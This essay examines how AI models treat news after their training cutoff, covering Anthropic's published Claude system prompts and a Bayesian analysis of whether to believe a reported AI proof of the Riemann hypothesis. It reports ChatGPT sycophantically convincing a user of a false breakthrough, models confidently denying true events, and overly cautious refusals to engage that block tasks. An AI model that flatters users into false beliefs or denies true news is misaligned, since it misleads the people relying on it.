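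These experiments are three years old, and larger models or better methods may do better now. But news about AI should change unusually many of a model's other beliefs. A model that learns of the Jacobian counterexample should also stop calling the conjecture open in three dimensions, raise its estimate of what AI systems can do in mathematics, and find the next such report less surprising. An edit that changes only the answer to "Is the Jacobian conjecture true?" would leave the model just as likely to deny that next report.

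## What Anthropic tells Claude about events after its cutoff

Retraining a model is slow and editing its parameters is risky, but a developer can add a sentence to a system prompt in minutes. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps in an archive that goes back to July 2024. The archive is a dated record of how the company has handled news that its models couldn't have learned in training. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, writes that no other major AI lab publishes the prompts for its chatbot.

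The record has a large gap because Anthropic doesn't publish the versions of the core prompt it uses in chats with web search turned on. According to *System prompts*, the index page of Anthropic's archive, the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with search turned off. The recent published prompts therefore mostly show what Claude should do when it can't look anything up.

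### The note on the 2024 election

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, it included a short note in their prompts to tell them that Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris in the November 2024 US presidential election and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Anthropic instructed them to mention this only when relevant. It kept the note for several later models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

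Willison explains that without the note, Claude would deny that Trump was president, because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election and had learned little about the next one. Anthropic gives no reason for the note in the prompt, but Willison's explanation is plausible. For four years, careful writers had corrected the claim that Trump won, and a model could easily apply that correction to the wrong election. Corrections of old AI hype could similarly make a model doubt a report of a real AI advance.

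The election took place before these models' cutoffs. Anthropic gave the end of January 2025 as Sonnet 4's reliable cutoff, almost three months after the vote, and the end of May 2025 as Opus 4.6's. That may be why they needed the note. The same prompts told Claude not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff, but this rule didn't cover an earlier election, so Claude could take its thin record of Trump's victory as a reason to deny it. Claude Sonnet 3.7's prompt contained no election note. Its cutoff was in October 2024, before the vote, so the general rule was enough.

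Anthropic dropped the note from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Willison attributes the change to the model's later cutoff of January 2026, but Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) shows that the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a cutoff of August 2025, already lacked the note. Anthropic published that prompt only twelve days after the Opus 4.6 prompt. A few more months of text about President Trump may have been enough to stop the denials, or Anthropic may have left the note in the Opus 4.6 prompt as a precaution.

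### A notice about Claude's own siblings

The next notice concerned Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both three days later to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Claude Opus 5, whose reliable cutoff is the end of May, could not have learned any of this in training.

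Anthropic put the whole sequence of dates into Opus 5's system prompt. Willison (2026) quoted the notice on 9 August and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. It was still in the 9 November version, which appears in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" if someone asks, and adds that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened".

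A model would have several reasons to doubt this story. The name Fable was new, Fable was supposedly more capable than Claude Opus, and a government had forced it off the market within three days. A false denial would also have been embarrassing, because Anthropic's product would have been denying a government action against Anthropic.

The notice is better written than the one about the election. It explains that the events came after the training cutoff and that Claude knows about them only from the notice, which gives Claude an ordinary reason for not remembering them. It also warns that things may have changed since, and tells Claude to check for newer information if it can search.

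Anthropic did not give the notice to every model that might need it. Claude Opus 4.7 has a cutoff of January 2026, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that the company added the names of the newest Claude models to the prompt on 9 November but didn't mention the suspension. If a user asks about the suspension with search turned off, Opus 4.7 should say that it can't tell. The September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has no notice either. Its knowledge runs to the end of June, so the model may have learned that Anthropic suspended its predecessor but not that access returned on 1 July.

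### The cutoff paragraph in Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's general rules about later events predate both notices. In the prompt for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told Claude never to suggest that events after its cutoff were "unverified or rumors" or inaccurate, since it couldn't know either way. If a user mentioned such an event, Claude could discuss it "as presented" without confirming it, denying it or repeating its cutoff date.

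Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, telling it to search without asking permission whenever a question might concern something after its cutoff. The model was to be especially careful to search for deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. In the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, published the following month, Anthropic instead told the model to say that it can't know and that the user can turn on web search.

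The prompts from 2026 follow the Haiku approach. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable cutoff. Claude should answer as a highly informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in. For current facts such as who holds an office, it should give its latest information, warn that this may be outdated and recommend a search. The central rule is that Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-Jun 2026 claims it can't verify without search". The same rule appears in the June prompt for Claude Fable 5, with a January cutoff, and in the November prompt for Opus 5, with a May cutoff.

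In 2025, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 that it "can't know" about events after its cutoff, but in its 2026 prompts it wrote that Claude "often can't know". This is more accurate, because a model can be sure that a scheduled election took place even if it doesn't know the winner. Anthropic also dropped its ban on calling later events rumours. A model could now reply that it has no record of a product and that the user may have seen a rumour, which has much the same effect as denying that the product exists.

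Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1, unlike the one for Fable 5, warns Claude not to make up details. If Claude can't verify a name, figure or web address, it should say so, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know. This warning should reduce made-up details about recent events, but it also requires Claude to be more suspicious of whatever it can't recall, so the prompt still needs the rule against denial.

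### Four kinds of instruction

Anthropic's instructions on later events do four different things, and each leaves some errors in place.

| Instruction | Example | Error it prevents | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the date | Today's date beside the cutoff, in Fable 5.1's prompt | Assuming that no time has passed since training | Taking the date for part of a story or test |
| Supply a fact | The election note and the suspension notice | Denying that particular event | Denying events that nobody wrote a note about |
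| Require agnosticism | "Neither confirms nor denies" | Denying or confirming a claim without evidence | Denying a claim that the model doesn't recognise as recent |
| Require a search | The rule for Sonnet 4.5 | Giving an outdated answer when a current one is available | Rejecting correct results or trusting old pages |

The 2025 prompts opened with the date. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that the date appears only once in Fable 5.1's prompt, a few lines from the end, and thinks this makes sense because of caching. A service can store its processing of a prompt's opening and reuse it in other conversations, but only up to the first word that differs. The new position probably also helps the model estimate how much news it has missed, because the date comes right after the cutoff. However, Alice Blair found with Gemini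 3 that a correct date is not always enough.

Facts supplied in a prompt have to be kept up to date. In the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November, Anthropic still calls its practice of redirecting some Fable queries to Opus "very recent", although it announced the practice in June, when it launched Fable 5. An outdated fact can even lead a model to deny later developments. Until late 2025, the prompts listed Anthropic's products and then stated, "There are no other Anthropic products." Once Anthropic released another product, that sentence gave Claude a reason to tell users the product didn't exist. By January 2026, Anthropic had replaced the sentence in the Opus 4.5 prompt with a statement that Claude doesn't know other details because they may have changed. Developers who write facts into a prompt should similarly allow for later ones.

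The search rule for Sonnet 4.5 told the model not to make overconfident claims about search results "or lack thereof", which would have helped in several of the earlier cases. A search for this morning's news may find nothing because no page is up yet, and a model that treats an empty result as proof that the event didn't happen will deny it more confidently than before. The citation checkers that flagged a paper after one failed lookup made the same mistake.

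The 2026 prompts don't include Sonnet 4.5's explicit order to search, but they are the versions for chats without search, so Anthropic may still use it elsewhere. Fable 5.1 told Willison that the published text is followed by further instructions for whichever features are on, including web search. Anthropic also tested whether questions about elections trigger a search, using more than 600 prompts about the US midterms alone. Those prompts covered candidates, voting procedures and key races, which should be easier for models to recognise as time-sensitive than a remark about a mathematical conjecture.

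### Testing the agnostic rule on AI news

Suppose a user tells Claude Fable 5.1 in August 2026, with search turned off, that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture. This is true and happened in July. Under the rule, Claude should reply that its knowledge ends in June, that it can't tell whether this happened, and that a web search would settle it, rather than deny the claim.

It is also better than what Cook got in July, when Claude insisted that nobody had found a counterexample. The prompts for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 already contained the agnostic rule by then, so if Cook was using one of these models in Anthropic's app, the rule didn't work. The problem may have been the question, which gave no date and mentioned the counterexample as a known fact. A model can apply a rule about recent events only if it recognizes that a claim might be about something recent, and "the conjecture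 is false" looks like a timeless statement. News about AI often looks timeless too. "Language models can't do X" has no date attached, so a model may defend it as a general truth.

Now suppose the user says that an AI model has proved the conjecture true in three dimensions, which is false. Claude should give the same reply as before. The rule has protected the user from a false confirmation, but it has also given identical answers to a true claim and its opposite. If the reply is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is

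P("I can't tell" | true) ÷ P("I can't tell" | false) = 1

and the user has learned nothing about the claim. A model that denied all unfamiliar AI news would be just as uninformative to anyone who knew its habit. The difference is that most users don't know it, and would take the denial as evidence.

The rule requires this reply only for claims that Claude can't verify without search. If the user pastes in Alpöge's formula, Claude can calculate the determinant and confirm the mathematics. If the user reports that an AI has found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude can reject the claim, because the theorem has been proved and later events can't change that. The rule also doesn't cover events that supposedly happened in 2024. If Claude has no record of a famous discovery from that year, that is evidence that the discovery didn't happen.

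The instruction to answer like a highly informed person from June 2026 seems to call for more than "I can't tell", even when Claude can't check a claim. If such a person heard in December about a new result in mathematics, they would have an opinion on whether it fitted the recent trend. Claude could likewise call a report plausible or surprising without confirming or denying it. Anthropic doesn't state this explicitly, and a cautious model may well answer only that it can't tell.

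The rule is least helpful when a task depends on the claim. In the earlier example, the user wants a note about switching to GPT-6 Astra and hasn't asked whether the model exists, so a paragraph about Claude's cutoff would mostly get in the way. Anthropic's 2024 wording handled this better because it allowed Claude to discuss a later event as the user presented it. The current prompts say only that Claude should mention its cutoff when relevant. A sensible reading is that Claude should write the note and keep any warning to a sentence.

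The prompt's rule concerns what Claude says, so it gives little guidance on what Claude should do as an agent. Some tasks require Claude to act on a claim it can't confirm. If a programmer asks Claude to put an unfamiliar model name into a program, Claude has to either write the name or leave it out, even if it won't confirm that the model exists. It should use the name, since a mistake would do little harm. But if the task were to delete a working system because a newer one had supposedly replaced it, Claude should check first.

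Other parts of a prompt can conflict with the agnostic rule. In a 2025 version of the Opus 4.1 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to point out flaws or lack of evidence in claims that were "dubious, incorrect, ambiguous, or unverifiable". A model without search cannot verify any report from after its cutoff, so this instruction encouraged Claude to criticize claims on which the agnostic rule required it to stay neutral. Anthropic left the instruction out of the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

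Anthropic also tells Claude to watch for users who may be losing touch with reality, and not to reinforce their beliefs. A model with an outdated picture of AI could mistake an accurate account of a recent breakthrough for a delusion. By February 2026, Anthropic had clarified in the Opus 4.6 prompt that reasonable disagreements with Claude are not a sign of detachment from reality. Anthropic doesn't connect this clarification with recent news, but it should help there too.

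### OpenAI, Google and the programming interface

Willison says Anthropic is the only major lab that publishes these prompts. If he is right, OpenAI and Google have no public archive to compare with Anthropic's. Outsiders know OpenAI's chat instructions mainly from extracted copies, such as those Amani and colleagues used, and it is hard to tell whether these copies are complete or current.

Google does publish advice for developers who build on its models, but the two lines it suggests for Gemini 3 Flash only state the year and the cutoff. A developer who wants the model to stay agnostic about claims it can't check has to add that instruction. Still, Google's advice reaches people who would get nothing from Anthropic's prompts.

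Anthropic's app prompts do not apply to its API. A developer who sends Claude a question through the API without a system prompt therefore gives it no date, no suspension notice and no agnostic rule. According to Willison, Claude Code and Cowork have separate prompts that Anthropic doesn't publish. Researchers who test models through the API also bypass the app prompts, so the error rates they measure may differ from those in the apps.

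Developers could copy Anthropic's cutoff paragraph into their own prompts, but they would have to insert the date and their model's cutoff themselves, and change both when they switch models. The paragraph also repeatedly refers users to a web search that many products don't have. The same wording may not work for every model, since the cutoff reminder in the citation tests affected models very differently.

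## Should a model believe a user who says AI proved the Riemann hypothesis

A system prompt can stop a model from denying a claim, but the model still has to judge how likely the claim is. Suppose that in December 2026, with web search off, a user tells Claude Fable 5.2 that an AI model has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The claim is true, but the model's training data ends in June, five months before the proof. There are good arguments both for doubting the user and for believing them.

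### The proof of 20 November

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from a well-understood family, every input that makes the function zero has a real part of 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof he had found with Claude. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement about curves over finite fields. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting the method to the whole numbers.

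Alpöge published 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean instead of a paper. The files had about 17 million lines and no comments. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that a draft in ordinary prose had run past 250,000 pages.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported on the first day that nobody had independently verified the proof. Lean's community certified it as correct a day later. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases this on four facts. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the steps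 of the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these checkers went through 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error.

A model in a chat can't do any of this. At ten words or symbols per line, the code contains about 170 million words or symbols, and a context that holds a million would fit less than 1% of it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with 76,000 lines, which a user might barely be able to paste in. But one of Rubinstein's checks of that version took five hours on a university's servers, and a model that can't run software can't perform it at all.

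The model also can't check the claim with a short calculation, as it could for the Jacobian counterexample. Computers had already checked trillions of zeros, and most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true. The surprising claim is that someone found a proof, and calculating more zeros can't test that. The user could paste in the Lean community's statement, but anyone can type such a statement, so the model would still have only testimony.

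### Hume and the Indian prince

David Hume made the classic case for doubting testimony in "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). When someone reports an improbable event, he argued, we should compare the improbability of the event with the improbability that the report is false, and reject whichever is greater. If T is the testimony and E the event, the testimony makes the event more likely than not only if

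P(T | E) × P(E) > P(T | not E) × P(not E)

Disbelief seems like the obvious response under Hume's rule, because mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years and chat users make mistakes every day.

But Hume also discussed a case closer to the model's situation than a miracle is. An Indian prince who had always lived in a hot climate refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince was right to demand strong testimony, but added that frost went beyond the prince's experience without contradicting it. People in Sumatra had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they couldn't be sure what would happen to it there. Similarly, a model trained on data up to June has no data about the mathematics done that November.

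Richard Price, who edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, objected to Hume in 1767 that we readily believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony. We believe a newspaper that prints the winning number of a lottery, although the odds against that number were enormous. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets and the newspaper misprints one result in a hundred. A misprint could name any of the other tickets, so the chance that the newspaper wrongly names this one is about one in a million.

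This defence works less well for the Riemann hypothesis because people who wrongly think they have solved a great problem tend to choose the most famous ones, so false reports are concentrated on those. A report that AI has proved an obscure conjecture would therefore be stronger evidence, relative to its prior, than one about the Riemann hypothesis.

### False alarms about AI and mathematics

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, as Maier points out, and almost all of them are wrong. Mentioning Lean does not make a claim reliable. *The Dissolution of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Hassanpour, 2025) offers a "formal Lean 4 proof" that the problem dissolves once mathematicians count 1 as a prime number. Lean only checks that a conclusion follows from the given definitions and assumptions, so code can compile without proving the Riemann hypothesis. This is why the community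 compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

Even a user with accurate news might have a different proof in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions a separate 940-page manuscript by a human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, who says it is far from ready.

A model with a June 2026 cutoff has probably also learned that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. In the news of November 2026, an employee of an AI company again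 announces that its model has solved a famous problem, so a model that remembers Weil's post could easily assume that the same mistake has been repeated.

By then, however, such announcements had a much better record. When OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in October 2026, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the results and repaired 14 within four days, which they consider normal for research at this level. They caution that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Maier, Bloom was more surprised by the Riemann proof's 250,000 pages than by the claim itself, which shows how much had changed in a year.

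The false alarm that came closest to a real proof was in August 2026. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the minimum share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas without success, then worked for another day and a half with about 60 subordinate copies of itself and found the new bound as a by-product.

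A reader could easily mistake this for a proof, or for two-thirds of one. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* corrects that impression, though it doesn't show how many people had it. The mathematician James Maynard told the magazine that these approaches offered no way to prove the hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would not prove it, because there are infinitely many zeros, and a vanishingly small share could still lie off the line.

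A user who told a model in August that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis would have been wrong, even though the company, the model and the paper were all real, but the same message would be true in December. A model with a June cutoff has no record of either event, but it can ask whether the user means a result about a percentage of the zeros or a complete proof that others have checked.

### When the user may be deluded

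Another reason for caution is that chatbots have convinced some users of mathematical breakthroughs that did not exist. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, the chatbot persuaded him that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. The New York Times, which analysed the conversation, reported that Brooks repeatedly asked whether the ideas were real and that ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt the theory after describing it to Gemini, which said the chance that it was true was close to zero.

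Gemini's scepticism helped Brooks, and developers rightly want models to respond like this. But the same scepticism could lead a model to dismiss an accurate report of Alpöge's proof. A model can tell the cases apart better by considering who made the discovery and who has checked it. Nobody outside the chat had confirmed Brooks's theory, whereas a user who reports the Riemann proof is describing a public event that others can look up. If the user instead says, "You and I proved the Riemann hypothesis tonight," the model should reply that this is very unlikely and explain what an independent check would involve.

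The risk of sycophancy is a reason not to confirm the news merely because the user is enthusiastic, but it is not a reason to deny it. A denial can also harm a user who really is losing touch with reality. If they have seen the headlines, they will conclude that the model is unreliable, and may then ignore a correct warning about a theory of their own. The user might also argue that if Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis, their own theory must be right too. The model can accept that Claude proved the hypothesis without accepting the user's theory, because checking one proof does not check another.

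### A prior for December

Whether a model should believe the user depends not only on how often such reports are false, but also on how probable a proof was in the first place. A model can easily estimate that probability for the wrong date. Its training data shows almost beyond doubt that the hypothesis was open in June 2026, but the user claims that AI proved it between June and December, which is consistent with that data. The prior therefore has to be the probability of a proof during those months.

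A model can estimate the prior probability of an AI proof from history. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of a first success next year, after n years without one, as 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 167 years without a proof, that is about 0.6% per year, or 0.25% over five months. Assuming that only one proof in 25 would come from AI lowers the estimate to about 1 in 10,000.

This estimate leaves out recent changes in mathematics, many of which were visible before the cutoff. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, settled a conjecture with a ChatGPT subscription. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Terence Tao's prediction that mathematics would soon "look and feel altogether different". On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved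 the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A model that knew of this trend might reasonably give AI a 5% chance per year of proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 2%, or 1 in 50, over five months.

There were also reasons not to assign a much higher probability. Tao has pointed out that "successes are announced and failures are not", so a list of successes doesn't show how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* measured this by giving five models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. According to Leech and colleagues, the 372 results that OpenAI released in October came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of roughly 9%. The Riemann hypothesis was presumably harder than most of these problems.

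Someone who knew what had happened in mathematics that autumn would choose a much higher prior. AI had already solved another of mathematics' million-dollar problems, on the equations of fluid motion, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

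A prior of 32% therefore relies on hindsight that a model with a June cutoff couldn't have had. The count also includes the Riemann hypothesis, although leaving it out changes little (31 of 99). More seriously, the figure treats all the problems as equally hard, so even someone who knew the count could reasonably have put the Riemann hypothesis well below 32%.

### One message and three priors

To see how much the prior matters, suppose that the user's message has a likelihood ratio of 50. This means that the model would receive such a message 50 times as often if AI had proved the hypothesis as it would if AI had not, for example in one chat out of 20,000 instead of one in a million. Nobody has measured this ratio, so 50 is only an illustration. Bayes' rule then gives

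odds after the message = odds before the message × 50

A prior of 1 in 50 is odds of 1 to 49, which the message raises to 50 to 49, or a probability of about 51%. The table gives the results for all three priors, with a weaker and a stronger message for comparison.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 50 | Likelihood ratio 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 50 | 9% | 51% | 91% |
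| 32% | 70% | 96% | 99.6% |

With a likelihood ratio of 50, the same message leaves one model almost sure that the news is false and another almost sure that it is true, even though both apply Bayes' rule correctly, because their priors differ. The message makes a proof more likely than not whenever the prior is above 1 in 51, so the models disagree about whether AI had more or less than about a 2% chance of proving the hypothesis in those five months.

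The ratio depends on what the user writes. "I heard AI solved Riemann" might justify a ratio of only 5, since people who had misread the August announcement would write the same thing. A message that gives the date, names Alpöge and describes the Lean community's checks justifies a higher ratio, because a confused reader is unlikely to give such a consistent account. A hoaxer could, though, and chatbots have made convincing detail easy to produce.

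The timing of the announcement could also make the model more suspicious. Maier notes that Alpöge's announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when the company had an obvious interest in good news. Alpöge calls the cynical interpretation false. The timing is a reason to doubt the company's word, but it matters much less once people outside the company have checked the proof.

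A model that gives the claim a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to reach even odds. Hardly any single chat message is that strong, and a pasted newspaper article might not be either. The model would seem to be ignoring the evidence, though its mistake was starting with too low a prior.

### How well models forecast scientific advances

Whether a model can choose a better prior depends partly on how well it forecasts. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The researchers turned each advance into questions about whether a result would appear by a certain date, which method would produce it, and when it would appear.

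The models were good at choosing the method, with GPT-5.4 picking the right one out of four 79% of the time. But every model was close to 50% accurate at predicting whether an advance would happen at all, when always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Three of the models leaned towards "no", but GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards "yes" and DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, so the study does not show a general bias towards disbelief.

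The date forecasts look more like a consistent bias, because all six models guessed too late. The median error was 4 months for Llama 3.3, 6.5 for GPT-5.4, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 for GPT-4o. But Wu and colleagues scored dates only for advances that had already happened, which makes even good forecasts look late. Suppose each of a hundred advances is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. A sensible forecaster would guess year five for all of them. If researchers score the forecasts after two years, they can include only the advances that have already arrived, and every guess will be at least three years too late.

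One question that Wu and colleagues asked models in advance avoids most of this problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI operates a computer, was 79.6%. The models had to predict when a system would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it the next month, earlier than any of the models had predicted. But this is only one example, and the researchers may have picked it because it had already been resolved.

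In a test on 100 advances in AI, human participants were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, an older model given the same background material. The participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but some half-remembered news may still have helped.

A simple trend line may predict AI progress better than a model's judgement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of AI ability and extrapolates the trend. Extrapolating from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed, when developers introduced models trained to reason. A model could extend such a trend from its own cutoff to estimate roughly how capable AI had become, but it could not determine from the trend whether that was enough to prove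 the Riemann hypothesis.

Human forecasters had trouble with that question too. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in about 2035. If that was their median date and the chance was the same every year, the forecast implies about a 3% chance of a proof over five months. With a likelihood ratio of 50, a model that started from 3% would reach 61%. Number theorists were almost as surprised as the forecasters. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens described one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker relative of the hypothesis, as something he had thought was "complete science fiction". So a model that put the chance at 1 in 50 in June would have shared the doubts of forecasters and number theorists.

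Anthropic noticed a similar doubt in Claude, which was initially sceptical that it could make meaningful progress on the August result. Messages such as "keep going" seem to have helped. The company suggests that Claude may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and AI models are limited, and that it perhaps "underestimates the rate of AI progress". This is only a guess about one project, but the same training data would also make a model inclined to doubt news about other AI systems.

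### Evidence about one's own confidence

A model that knows its training cutoff has a reason to distrust its own certainty. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether one's reasoning on a question was sound, as opposed to first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security hole. A highly reliable evaluator then warns the agent that investigations of this kind are usually defective. The evaluator has not found any particular error, and in this case the warning is wrong.

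Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. On "defeat" views, the warning removes the agent's justification, so it should give up its conclusion. On the "right-reason" view, the agent should keep its conclusion and reject the warning, because its reasoning was in fact sound. Others hold that the agent can rationally keep its conclusion while believing that it is unjustified.

The model can answer the user without settling this dispute, because the philosophers disagree about misleading warnings, and the warning that comes with a training cutoff is accurate. The model is missing five months of mathematics. It would also be unsound for the model to infer "certainly open in December" from "open in June", so even the right-reason view doesn't justify insisting that the hypothesis is still unproved.

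Agolli also describes an error called bootstrapping, in which someone dismisses a warning by appealing to the conclusion that the warning calls into question. A model does this if it replies that the user's source must be wrong because the Riemann hypothesis is open. ChatGPT did much the same when it used its belief that María Corina Machado had not won the Nobel Peace Prize as proof that The New York Times had made a mistake.

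However, the cutoff is not evidence that the user is right. It would apply equally to a claim that AI has settled whether P equals NP, a famous question in computer science that was still open in late November. A model that gave up every belief that might be outdated could say nothing useful about the present. Agolli argues that a negative judgement about one's own reasoning can be a good reason to check a conclusion, qualify it or delay acting on it, without being a reason to abandon it. The model can therefore keep assuming that a problem is open until someone says otherwise, but it shouldn't use that assumption to rebut them.

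### Four ways to answer

The model's reply should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do, as well as on how likely the report is to be true. The model could deny the claim, accept it, say that it can't tell, or answer conditionally, stating what would follow if the report is true and what would follow if it isn't.

| Policy | What can go wrong | Cost in idle talk | Cost in high-stakes use |
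|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | The proof is real | The user doubts the news or stops trusting the model | The user discards a valid result or delays work that depends on it |
| Accept | The report is false | The user repeats a rumour | A paper, product or investment depends on a proof that doesn't exist |
| Stay agnostic | The user gets little help | A dull reply | Some delay while the user checks |
| Reason conditionally | The user overlooks the "if" | A slightly longer reply | Much the same as accepting, if nobody checks |

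The best reply depends on the probability p that the proof is real and on how bad each mistake would be. As a made-up example, suppose an agnostic reply has a penalty of 1 because it is unhelpful, and that in casual conversation a wrong denial or a wrong acceptance has a penalty of 10. Denial then has an expected penalty of 10 × p, so it is better than agnosticism if p is below 10%. Acceptance has an expected penalty of 10 × (1 − p), so it is better than agnosticism if p is above 90%.

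At 51%, the model should therefore neither deny nor accept the news. At 96%, it could accept the news and talk about the proof. At 0.5%, denial has the lowest expected loss, so a model can weigh the possible errors sensibly and still tell the user something false. If wrongly accepting the news has a loss of 1,000, as it might in high-stakes use, the model shouldn't accept it until p is above 99.9%. With a likelihood ratio of 50, none of the three priors gives a probability that high.

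Conditional reasoning is usually better than plain agnosticism because many questions have the same answer whether or not the report is true. If a user worries that the proof will break the encryption on their bank account, the model can explain that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't by itself provide a fast way to factor large numbers, and that attackers could already assume the hypothesis was true. The model can say this without deciding whether to believe the news, and Anthropic's rule against confirming or denying later events allows it.

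In casual conversation, a good reply might be: "My training data ends in June, so I have no record of this. It would be a huge result, but AI was improving quickly at mathematics, so I wouldn't rule it out. Did anyone outside the company check the proof?" If the user mentions the Lean community's certification, the model can explain what that involves and discuss what the proof would mean. Unlike a model that plays along, this one shows the user that it is unsure and still treats the conversation as real.

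More is at stake when a mathematician asks the model to revise a paper. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or a generalised version of it, and the author may want to delete the words "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis" from a theorem. The model can prepare the revision, but it should ask the author which functions the theorem concerns and ask them to read the Lean community's statement before submitting. Alpöge's proof covers the zeta function and a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families, so an author who is right about the news could still delete an assumption that the theorem needs.
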